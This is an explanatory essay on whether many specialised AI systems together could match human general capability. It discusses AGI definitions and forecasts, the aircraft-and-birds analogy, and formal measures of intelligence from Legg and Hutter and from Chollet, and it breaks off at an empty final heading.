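# Whether specialised machines can together match the generality of human capability

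## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as playing chess, translating a letter or reading a scan. For most of its history the field has advanced one task at a time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016, and the same company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. None of these systems can do the others' work. Specialised machines now equal or beat nearly everyone at a long and growing list of separate tasks. The question is whether a large enough collection of them would together match the general capability of human beings, or whether people have something that no collection of separate skills provides.

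A *specialised system* is a machine built or trained for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A chess engine, for example, only takes in a position and returns a move. A *general-purpose model* is a single trained model intended for many unrelated kinds of task. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose because the same model can summarise a contract, write computer code and explain a joke.

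The border between specialised and general-purpose models is not sharp. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose, because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks. The European Commission's working definition, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), would exclude a pure molecule model, because it covers only models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Either definition would class a chess engine as specialised and a large language model as general-purpose.

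A machine with human breadth is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?* that Ben Goertzel introduced the term around 2007 as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs. Todd adds that one person can learn skills as different as ball games, mathematics and selling food, "all in a single package". A collection of specialised machines does not start out as a single package, and whether that matters depends on what "together" means.

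### Coverage, integration and adaptation

The word has three readings, each of which adds a requirement to the one before. An example with invented scores shows how they differ. Suppose an office owns three machines: one turns recorded speech into text, one works on written pages, and one plays chess. The office tests the machines and an ordinary competent employee on four tasks, with a hundred items per task, and counts the items each gets right. Each test is a small *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.

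| Task | Speech machine | Page machine | Chess machine | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a recorded Portuguese message | 95 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Translate a Portuguese page into English | 0 | 88 | 0 | 80 |
| Proofread an English page | 0 | 90 | 0 | 85 |
| Find the best move in a chess position | 0 | 15 | 99 | 40 |

Each machine does poorly on its own. The page machine has the highest average of the three, about 48, compared with the employee's 74. But if the best machine is used for each task, the scores are 95, 88, 90 and 99, which average 93 and beat the employee on every task. The collection then has *coverage*, meaning that for every task on a given list, some machine in the collection does at least as well as people do. In symbols, let s(m, t) be the score of machine m on task t, and h(t) the human score. Coverage holds if, for every t on the list, the largest s(m, t) over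 all the machines is at least h(t). Adding a task to the list can therefore break coverage, but adding a machine to the collection cannot.

*Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) comes close to saying that coverage is enough. It argues that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with only weak links between them, would count as general intelligence because human expertise is itself mostly a collection of narrow skills. Kilov is replying to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who hold that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would be no real progress towards intelligence.

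If a customer leaves a recorded message in Portuguese and the manager wants it in English, the job combines two tasks from the list, transcribing and then translating. The machines lead in both, but nothing connects the one that transcribes speech to the one that translates text. A person has to recognise that the job has two parts, start the first machine, pass its output to the second and judge whether the result makes sense. A collection of machines has *integration* when it takes on a task and completes it without a person choosing, ordering or joining the machines.

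The scores on the separate tasks also don't determine the score on the whole job, which would have to be tested directly. If each step succeeds independently at its tested rate, the machines get 0.95 × 0.88 of the messages right from end to end, or about 84 in a hundred, and the employee gets 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74. But an employee who does both steps may notice during the translation that a sentence is nonsense and go back to the recording. If this corrects half of the failures, the employee reaches about 87 and the ranking reverses. The page machine's score of 88 came from clean pages, and a transcript with a misheard surname and no punctuation might lower it. A well-made link between the machines could also add a check.

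*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is concerned with integration when it describes a "patchwork AGI", a group of AI agents (programs that act towards a goal, for instance by searching the web or running code) none of which is generally capable alone. In the paper's example, the group produces a financial report. An orchestrator, the component that splits up a job and hands out the parts, sends one agent to find market news and company filings. Another agent extracts revenue and income from the filings, a third runs code to analyse the trend, and the orchestrator writes up the result. The group can produce the analysis, though no member can do so alone. The paper also uses the term, in a weaker sense, for groups that include people, provided that the people do only narrow pieces of work while the machines set the objectives and coordinate. In the office, people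 set the objectives and coordinate, while the machines do the narrow work.

Suppose the office installs a linking program that recognises recordings, sends them to the speech machine and forwards the text to the page machine. The customer's message now comes out in English without anyone's help. Then the customs authority brings in a new form, and the manager wants forty of them filled in. This is a fifth task that was not on the list. The employee reads the instructions, spoils the first few forms, and by the afternoon is getting three in four right. The machines get none right, and would still get none right the next day. The office can buy a fourth machine, and coverage then holds again for a list of five, but people had to notice the gap and build the machine. *Adaptation* holds when the collection can come to do tasks that were not on the list when its makers put it together. The definitions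 do not settle the factual questions of how often unlisted tasks turn up in practice and how much a very long list would reduce them.

Several definitions distinguish narrow from general AI more by adaptation than by the number of tasks a system can perform. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines narrow AI as a system that performs one function at human level or better but lacks the human ability to adapt to new goals and contexts. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) does not count tasks at all. It defines a system as narrow if someone else has to adapt it when the context changes. By that definition, even foundation models (large models, including language models, on which developers build many different applications) are mostly narrow, although most of their users would not describe them that way.

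Other schemes mix breadth and adaptation. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems on a grid of performance and generality. In the version reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), Deep Blue and AlphaGo are "narrow" systems that perform at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults, while "general" systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can also learn new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found a choice between narrow and general too coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five levels of generality, from an agent that masters a single game but cannot carry anything over to closely related games, up to an agent that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. The top level is defined by breadth, so a collection of specialised machines that covered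 the whole suite would have a fair claim to it, if the collection counts as an agent.

### Which people the machines have to match

The employee's column also involves a choice of which person to use as the standard. Here the employee stands for one typical person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do the same in *From AGI to ASI*, where they set AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, a rough mark on a scale they borrow from a formal definition of intelligence. Others set the mark a little higher. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues against going much higher, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and a definition that nearly all of them fail no longer describes it.

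A stricter standard is the best person at each task. Suppose the best transcriber scores 99, the best translator 98, the best proofreader 99 and the best chess player 96. Coverage now fails in three of the four rows, though the machines and tests are the same. But nobody has all four of those scores. The expert column combines the scores of four people, much as the machines' winning scores come from three machines. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) remarks that very few people are equally good in all kinds of intelligence, if this could be measured at all.

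The remaining standard is humanity as a whole, with its division of labour. This includes more than the best individual performance at each task, because people also work together and teach one another. A transcriber and a translator can work for the same agency, and when a new customs form appears, somebody learns it and teaches the rest. Genewein and colleagues use a standard of this sort for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. To show how demanding this is, they picture tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and a machine that reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard. AlphaFold and AlphaGo do not qualify because each is superhuman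 in only a single domain. A collection of machines can still count as one ASI, since Genewein and colleagues accept that an ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

The sensible standard depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to hire a clerk or rent a set of machines will compare the set with one person. Someone asking whether machines could run an economy has to compare groups of machines with groups of people.

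### Why forecasters care

Three readings and three standards make nine versions of the question "When will machines match people?", and the forecast dates differ depending on the version. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg puts even odds on "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI", which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. Under the test Legg proposes, a system must first pass all the typical tasks. Teams of people with full access to it then spend months searching for a weak point, and the system qualifies only if they find none. Such a search will find tasks that a list of typical ones leaves out, such as filling in customs forms.

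The panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. The survey, from April and May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if so. The same experts expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2030, two decades before their median year for AGI.

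A footnote to the same post sets a different standard: beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The definition also doesn't settle whether a thousand specialised machines sold under one subscription would count as "a system". Some expert surveys use the phrase "unaided machines", which excludes human help but leaves the same question open.

*When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, lists four feats within reach of a typical college-educated person: passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human), scoring 90% on a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, reaching the 75th percentile in a school mathematics exam, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than a hundred hours of play. Four specialised machines might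 manage these between them, so the question requires a "single unified software system", one that can for example explain its reasoning on an exam problem, and excludes a set of sub-systems "cobbled together" for the separate feats. Because this rule covers how a system is built as well as what it can do, it could in principle disqualify a collection that did everything a person does. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), a later and more demanding question on the same site, had a median answer of June 2033 in late October 2025.

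Public claims that AGI is near, or already here, vary in the same way. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) compares two of them. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he was "70 to 80% there", referring to AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, by which he meant an agent able to create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, which is consistent with his claim because a single commercial success is a different standard from building a company with its division of labour.

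A forecast cannot be checked when its date comes unless it says which reading of the question it uses. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from an annual survey of the field, ends a list of nine forecasts with an entry that reads only "AGI 2027." The publication's own rule is that a prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline (State of AI Report, 2026), but this entry has only a deadline. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), singles it out for that reason.

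A definition can be useful without providing a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates definitions of AGI partly on whether they can be run as a test, and gives *Levels of AGI* only partial credit. Morris and colleagues describe what suitable benchmarks would need to be like but don't supply them, and how human percentiles translate into levels remains open. Two people who accept the paper's grid could therefore still place the same machine in different cells.

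## The comparison with aircraft and birds

Aircraft are a common example in arguments about specialised machines. No aeroplane can do everything a bird does, but aeroplanes carry people across oceans. In 2022 the writer Alexey Guzey turned the comparison into a satire, *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs*. Its unimpressed narrator describes planes, rockets and helicopters as "artificial flight" machines, each built for something narrow, and birds as the only known "general flight" machines.

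The narrator offers three proofs. An eagle can catch a goat, throw it off a cliff and eat it, which no plane could do in 1922 or in 2022. A cuckoo chick can push its rivals' eggs out of a nest, and a hummingbird can hold steady in violent air. The narrator dismisses flying high and fast as merely doing well on "benchmarks", and concludes that carrying messages, carrying cargo and hunting will remain safe jobs for birds for decades. Worried birds are advised to learn to supervise planes or to invest in their children's education. In the last lines, the narrator doubts that aircraft could ever change war, business or travel, let alone reach space. The piece satirises a familiar kind of commentary on AI that lists things people can do and machines can't, and infers that little will change.

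A note at the top warns that GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote parts of the essay and that some of its facts may be untrue. The essay says that birds beat their wings at most three times a second, but hummingbirds, one of its own examples, beat theirs dozens of times. It also says that planes can't navigate by themselves, although autopilots routinely follow a planned route. It gives no source for its claim that birds lift a given mass with orders of magnitude less energy than planes. The argument doesn't depend on any of these claims.

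During the Second World War, the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to steer missiles, though the weapon was never used in combat. His essay *Pigeons in a Pelican*, republished online in 2014, explains that devices that could find a target by radiation, noise or radar reflections were not always available, and that an animal was probably cheaper, more compact and especially good at recognising patterns. The bird would watch the target while the machine flew.

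### What the argument supports

Without the jokes, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Aircraft have never matched birds across the board.
2. Aircraft changed transport and war all the same.
3. So a machine can change the world without matching its natural model across the board.
4. Thinking machines stand to people roughly as aircraft stand to birds.
5. So thinking machines can change the world without matching people across the board.

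The history is hard to dispute, and one real case is enough to refute the view that a machine must match its natural model before it can matter. The likeness between the two cases is more open to question. But even a perfect likeness would support a conclusion only about importance. It would not show that all the world's aircraft together equal a bird. The satire depends on their falling short, because the narrator's complaints are funny only if they are true. The example therefore counts against the claim that a collection of specialists adds up to general capability.

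The world's aircraft together cannot do everything a bird does, even with the best machine chosen for each task. The collection has grown, but people had to see each gap and build a machine to fill it, much as the office with the customs forms had to buy a fourth machine. Helicopters, which can hover, came a generation after the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series on the history of technology. The designs remain very different, and NASA's documentary history of aerodynamics (2023) covers rotary-wing aircraft, supersonic design and the jetliner in three separate volumes.

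One reader of Guzey's essay drew the stronger conclusion that language models will soon perform the most important mental functions, as planes perform the important functions of flying. The reader expects people to stay better at some things, such as motor control or humour, but thinks this won't mean intelligence is unsolved, just as the eagle's advantages over planes don't mean flight is unsolved. This conclusion goes beyond the five steps because it assumes that somebody can say which functions are the important ones.

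Sceptics also use the comparison. Alan Blackwell's book *Moral Codes*, quoted in *He had me at "egg"* (2023), criticises the idea that today's learning algorithms will grow into humanlike minds, with emotion and consciousness, as computing power increases. Blackwell writes that some people compare this to expecting an aeroplane to lay an egg if it flies fast enough. His view is compatible with Guzey's, because making a machine better at what it already does need not give it a new ability, and the machine may transform the world without one.

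### Earlier versions of the comparison

The comparison is almost as old as AI research. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made an early version of it in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines". A bibliography reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books (2011) dates the RAND paper to 30 September 1960 and its publication in the magazine *Datamation* to March 1963. Campaigne's *Time Is*, written in 1962 or later, also calls the development of flying a useful analogy and recalls that people dreamed for centuries of imitating birds.

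The fullest early treatment of the comparison is in Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), in a section headed "On Computational Wings", a title they reused for a 1998 article. They argue against the idea that AI should aim to pass for human in the Turing test. For centuries, they argue, inventors applied a similar test to flight, trying to build a machine that flew like a bird. Some put beaks on their machines, and a 1911 textbook still described flapping wings. Copying everything was reasonable while nobody knew which parts mattered. But progress came when engineers set separate goals, such as lift, enough power for the weight, and control of each kind of turn, and met them by any means that worked.

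Hayes and Ford want AI to do the same, and they look forward to owning several "useful idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. They say a collection of such techniques would never pass the Turing test because it would be "both far too good and far too bad." It would be superhumanly fast and skilled at some things and curiously inept at others. They don't regard this difference from a person as a failure.

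Their history is slightly oversimplified. They say that engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial flyers and only afterwards recognised it in a gull's wing. But according to Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, nearly all aircraft until near the end of the First World War had wings whose curved section imitated a bird's. The propeller, however, has no counterpart in birds. Engineers seem to have copied some features and dropped others, and the developers of artificial neural networks, who borrowed loosely from the brain, have done much the same. Ford's position was also a minority one. Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* describes it as controversial among AI researchers, many of whom still hoped to build robots that would pass the test.

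Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) used a bird as narrator before Guzey did. Its narrator, a puffin with a doctorate, defines flight as powered, feathered movement through the air by flapping wings, which rules out bats and insects. To count as "Strong A.F.", an artificial flier must pass the "Tern Test" by convincing an average bird that it is a flying bird. The puffin suspects that even a machine that passed might be a hollow doll that only appears to fly. The piece satirises people who say that a machine which does the work of thinking still wouldn't really be thinking. Guzey's narrator, by contrast, accepts that planes really move through the air and doubts only that they will achieve much.

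### What birds do and aircraft do not

Hayes and Ford noted that aeroplanes fly at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, and miles above the clouds, but doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish from the sea. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), adds that aircraft come nowhere near the energy efficiency of birds. The table lists these points with others that are common knowledge. Where aircraft are behind, the last column gives the reason.

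| Ability | Birds | Aircraft | Reason aircraft are behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower than sound, even in a dive | Mach 3 (Hayes and Ford) | Aircraft lead |
| Height | Some species cross high mountains | Miles above the clouds (Hayes and Ford) | Aircraft lead |
| Payload | A message, for a carrier pigeon | Hundreds of passengers | Aircraft lead |
| Range | Some species cross oceans without landing | Airliners do so with passengers | Aircraft lead once there is a load to carry |
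| Energy use | Much more efficient (Kokotajlo) | Less efficient | Wanted, but hard to achieve |
| Perching on a branch | Routine | Only small experimental drones | Little use for large aircraft |
| Foraging | Birds find their own food | People supply fuel, though sunlight powers a few craft | Fuel is easier |
| Self-repair | Wounds heal and feathers regrow | Mechanics do the repairs | Wanted, but hard to achieve |
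| Reproduction | Birds lay eggs | Factories build aircraft | Nobody wants it in a bird's form |

Such lists can go out of date. Hayes and Ford doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on branches, but in 2021 engineers at Stanford University demonstrated a small drone with birdlike legs that could. Similarly, The Engines of Our Ingenuity says that nobody has made a workable ornithopter, an aircraft driven by flapping wings, but Air & Space's *Ready, Set, Flap* describes a piloted one under test in Toronto, where microcomputers and composite materials had revived the idea.

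A commenter on Guzey's essay explains why some of the gaps remain. Someone could build a machine that dragged a goat off a cliff and digested it in a tank to charge a battery, but nobody does because it would make no sense. Artificial systems "cheat" by using hydrocarbons or solar power, the commenter writes, and there may never be a reason to stop. A missing ability can therefore mean either that engineers don't know how to supply it or that they know of something better.

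This reply works for goats, foraging and eggs, but not for energy efficiency or self-repair, since any airline would pay for a plane that burned much less fuel or mended its own cracks. It is even weaker when applied to people. Most of what a bird does is of no use to an airline, so few customers notice what planes leave out, but much of what people do at work is on the list because somebody already pays for it. If a collection of machines can't fill in the new customs form, a manager can't dismiss the failure by saying that nobody wants the form filled in.

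### Whether a complicated brain shows that the task is hard

Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, uses birds to argue that another common inference is bogus. The inference is that machines able to do the brain's work must be far away because the brain is intricate, efficient and poorly understood. The essay is about "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

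It presents two debates, one about AI today and one about flight in the late 1800s. In the modern debate, a character called Shorty says that brains are giant neural networks, so large enough artificial networks, trained for long enough, should reach human ability within a few years. Longs, the opponent, answers that brains learn by a different method, that cells other than neurons may matter, and that brains can reassign their parts after damage. In the older debate, Shorty says that flying machines will follow soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle does. Longs answers that birds flap, that tiny eddies among the feathers may matter, and that nobody knows how birds soar or steer. People built aeroplanes while these aspects of birds were still mysterious.

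Brains would look just as complicated even if a simple network ten times the size could do the same work, because evolution can refine a brain more easily than enlarge it. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth harder, so natural selection favours intricate designs that make a small brain more capable. Such designs arise with little difficulty because selection acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations. A longer childhood would allow more learning but also bring more chances of dying young, so instincts replace some learning. Much of the brain's complexity may also direct the animal towards reproduction without adding to its ability.

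Probability theory expresses this compactly. Let *hard* and *easy* be the two hypotheses about the engineers' task, and let C be the observation that the brain is complicated. Then

odds of hard to easy, given C = (odds before) × P(C | hard) / P(C | easy).

If evolution produces complicated brains whether the task is hard or easy, both probabilities are close to one, and so is their ratio. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks a complicated brain is 99% likely if the task is hard and 95% likely if it is easy. Observing a complicated brain raises their probability that the task is hard from 50% to 51%.

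Kokotajlo also says that a better argument from some property of the brain would have to show that the machines probably require it, and that engineers won't obtain it soon after they have enough computing power. One example is learning from little data, at which people far outdo the AI systems of the time. This difference proves little on its own, because a bird as wasteful of energy as a plane would probably die, yet planes work fine. The stronger version is that transformative tasks, such as running a company or designing a chip, offer few examples to learn from, and that decades of research and ever larger networks will not close the gap. Kokotajlo accepts the form of this argument but is not convinced by it. Someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft were far off because of energy efficiency, which they turned out not to need, or flight control, which turned out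 not to be difficult enough to delay them for long.

The essay's evidence is a graph comparing the power-to-weight ratios of engines through history with that of bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected data on as many engines as possible. The engines' ratios rise over time, and powered flight began at about the time they matched that of birds. Kokotajlo had guessed this before seeing the data, and concludes that insight and experiment, including the Wright brothers' trial and error, determined who flew first but not in which decade. Nanjajjar found no figures for many engines, most of the steam entries use the weight of a whole locomotive, and the value for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the overall picture.

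A bigger difficulty is that flight is a single case. One reader pointed out that nuclear fusion supports the opposite conclusion. Stars are the natural model, and an optimist could have named temperature and pressure as the key variables and expected stronger magnets to solve the remaining problems, but engineers have struggled with those problems for decades. Another reader noted that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once, which suggests that flight may be the easier problem. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and asks for a survey of other inventions with obvious natural counterparts.

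The graph also can't show whether engines were the only thing holding flight back, or whether the Wrights solved the problem of control in the same years in which engines became good enough. Hayes and Ford's account fits the second explanation better, since they credit the Wrights with solving several problems besides power for the weight. A mistake in Kokotajlo's essay also favours that explanation. To show that very powerful engines would make clever design unnecessary, Kokotajlo imagined a simple craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. Readers replied that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. Kokotajlo admitted the mistake, and later wrote that it was a reason to take more seriously the possibility that AI research is missing important insights.

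One reader agreed that the brain's complexity proves little, but predicted from measured trends in neural network training that networks would not learn as efficiently from data as people do. Kokotajlo granted that this matters most for early dates, since a network that learns inefficiently needs more computing power to train, and computing power can't grow much in a short time.

The argument mainly limits what a sceptic can infer about a collection of specialists. A sceptic who says that people have common sense, or emotion, or a unified mind, and that no set of machines does, still has to show that the work requires it. The argument gives no reason to think that specialists would together match a person, because Shorty's hopes rest on one very large network. But Kokotajlo adds that AI needn't reach human level to be transformative, since sufficiently powerful tools for research and development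 would be enough, so here too AI could be important without being general.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Flight has a physical criterion that everyone accepts. An aircraft flies level when its lift equals its weight, and an equation of the same form gives the lift for a gull and for an airliner:

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. No feathers appear in the equation. This is why Guzey's narrator and the puffin are both ridiculous: they have confused flying with being a bird.

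General capability has no such equation, though some writers have hoped for one. *Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a reply to the philosopher John Searle's criticisms of AI, proposes to define the field much as aerodynamics is defined, by general laws that would hold for both people and machines. Hayes and Ford gave computer science the role of aerodynamic theory. But there is still no accepted quantity that could be measured to show that a machine is capable enough, and definitions of AGI still differ on which tasks to include and which people to compare machines with.

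The missing criterion makes the narrator's complaints harder to dismiss. A plane that can't throw a goat off a cliff flies just as well, because throwing goats is not part of flying. But generality means being able to do many different things, so a collection of machines is less general if it can't learn a new form, or can't tell that a recorded message needs transcribing before anyone can translate it. A single gap need not be decisive, since no person can do everything either. But anyone who wants to dismiss a missing task as irrelevant, as the reply about aircraft did, now needs an argument about that task.

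The other difference is that aircraft depend on people. People design them, choose the routes, load the cargo, repair the engines and decide when a helicopter would serve better than a plane. Aircraft changed the world because people made them work together with other systems and adapted their use as needs changed. The history of flight is therefore good evidence of what specialised machines can do under general-purpose supervision, but it provides little evidence of what they could do without it.

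People supervise AI systems and are also the standard against which those systems are compared. Because people design, repair and redirect machines, a collection of specialised AI systems would have to do so too to match human generality. While people still do this work, such a collection may be useful but incomplete, like the world's aircraft. No aircraft has ever designed its successor, so aviation offers no precedent for machines taking over this work.

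## Whether people are general

In the office and in aviation, people supplied the generality that the machines lacked. Some researchers deny that people have this generality. If a person is a collection of specialised skills, a large enough collection of specialised machines would match that person. Whether people are general depends partly on what "general" means, and two attempts to define intelligence mathematically set different standards.

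### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg, who gave the forecast of "minimal AGI", and Marcus Hutter proposed the broader definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reviewed what psychologists mean by intelligence and summed it up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and sometimes rewards it. In one example, somebody tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and a right guess earns a dollar. A sensible agent guesses one head each time, but changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

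The definition is a sum over all environments μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes in everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that supplies the next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
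- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed reference computer.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as the same success in one that takes 20. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The data don't rule out 58, and people reject it only because the formula is much more complicated.

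Deep Blue has very little intelligence by this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is a complex environment and has a small weight, and Deep Blue fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

They didn't apply the formula to collections, but doing so is easy. Suppose each of a thousand board games takes 1,000 bits to describe. A perfect engine for one of them scores at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and a thousand perfect engines together score about 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, which is still almost zero. The agent also has to be a single rule, and it isn't told which environment it is in. A collection therefore has no score until something joins the machines and works out which of them to use.

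People may not do very well either. Legg and Hutter expect them to exploit the structure of extremely simple environments, but describe the brain as "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the human senses. They wonder whether some learning algorithms would outscore a person, and leave that question to be answered by experiment.

The experiment is hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach the value in the limit. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Switching to another one changes K by at most a fixed number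 of bits, but even ten bits can change a weight a thousandfold.

### Efficiency in learning new tasks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thinks no single absolute scale of intelligence is possible. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills within a chosen range of tasks. Skill is a poor guide, he argues, because developers can produce it by supplying enough examples. Given unlimited examples, a program that stores past situations and copies the response to the nearest one could master any video game, but it would have learned nothing that helps with another game. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also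 play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

In Chollet's formula, each task contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average contribution over the range. Value is how much the assessor cares about the task, and skill is the level that counts as having solved it. The other three terms compare the lengths of computer programs, with the shortest program that solves the task as the unit. Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant information that the system takes from training, and a slow learner that needs the same lesson repeatedly is charged for it each time. Generalisation difficulty is the part that neither the built-in knowledge nor the simplest perfect answer to the training examples supplies. The full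 formula also averages over the possible courses of training, and a course that doesn't bring the system up to the required skill adds nothing.

In the customs form example, with invented numbers, an employee and a trainable machine both start with 0.2 of the solution and have to work out 0.6 of it for themselves. The employee learns the other 0.2 from seeing the examples once, and so scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The machine needs every lesson five times, so its experience is 1.0 and its score is 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. They fill in the form equally well after training, but the employee is three times as intelligent at this task.

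Chollet calls people general only in a limited sense, and compares mental ability with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna. They can also swim lakes and climb Everest, but they are useless on Venus, in the deep ocean and almost everywhere else in the universe. The mind has similar limits. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points on a map by eye, but they do worse at finding the longest route than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. They solve two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones less well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all.

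These gaps aren't a problem for Chollet's definition, because the assessor chooses the range of tasks, and he recommends tasks that matter to people. Sampling those tasks is difficult. He built a benchmark of small visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, that should need no learned knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

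### What the No Free Lunch theorem shows

Sceptics about generality often appeal to a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two methods of searching for the best solution to a problem do equally well on average over every possible problem, with all problems counted equally. A similar result holds for prediction, and a complete example of it fits into eight lines.

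Three closed boxes each hold a red or a blue ball. A player opens the first two and guesses the colour of the ball in the third. One player, the copier, guesses the colour of the second ball, and another, the contrarian, guesses the opposite colour.

| Balls in the boxes | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, red | right | wrong |
| red, red, blue | wrong | right |
| red, blue, red | wrong | right |
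| red, blue, blue | right | wrong |
| blue, red, red | right | wrong |
| blue, red, blue | wrong | right |
| blue, blue, red | wrong | right |
| blue, blue, blue | right | wrong |

Each player is right in four of the eight arrangements. Anyone else would be too, however clever, because for any first two balls, the list has one arrangement with red in the third box and one with blue.

Now suppose a factory fills nine in ten boxes with balls of a single colour, and picks each ball's colour at random for the rest. The copier is now right 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time, and the contrarian 5%. The theorem still holds, but it isn't relevant here because the eight arrangements are no longer equally common.

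Real tasks resemble the factory's boxes. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make our universe a special environment, so the tasks that arise in it are far from an even sample of all possible problems. He concludes from the theorem only that a learner must start with some assumptions. Human infants seem to have several, for example that objects don't vanish and that other creatures have goals. Such broad assumptions help with a great many tasks.

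The theorem does not favour specialists either. A chess engine, or a million different engines, would do no better than guessing across all possible problems. How many kinds of task one learner can handle depends on how much structure the tasks share, which is an empirical question that the theorem does not settle. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

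### Is human generality an illusion?

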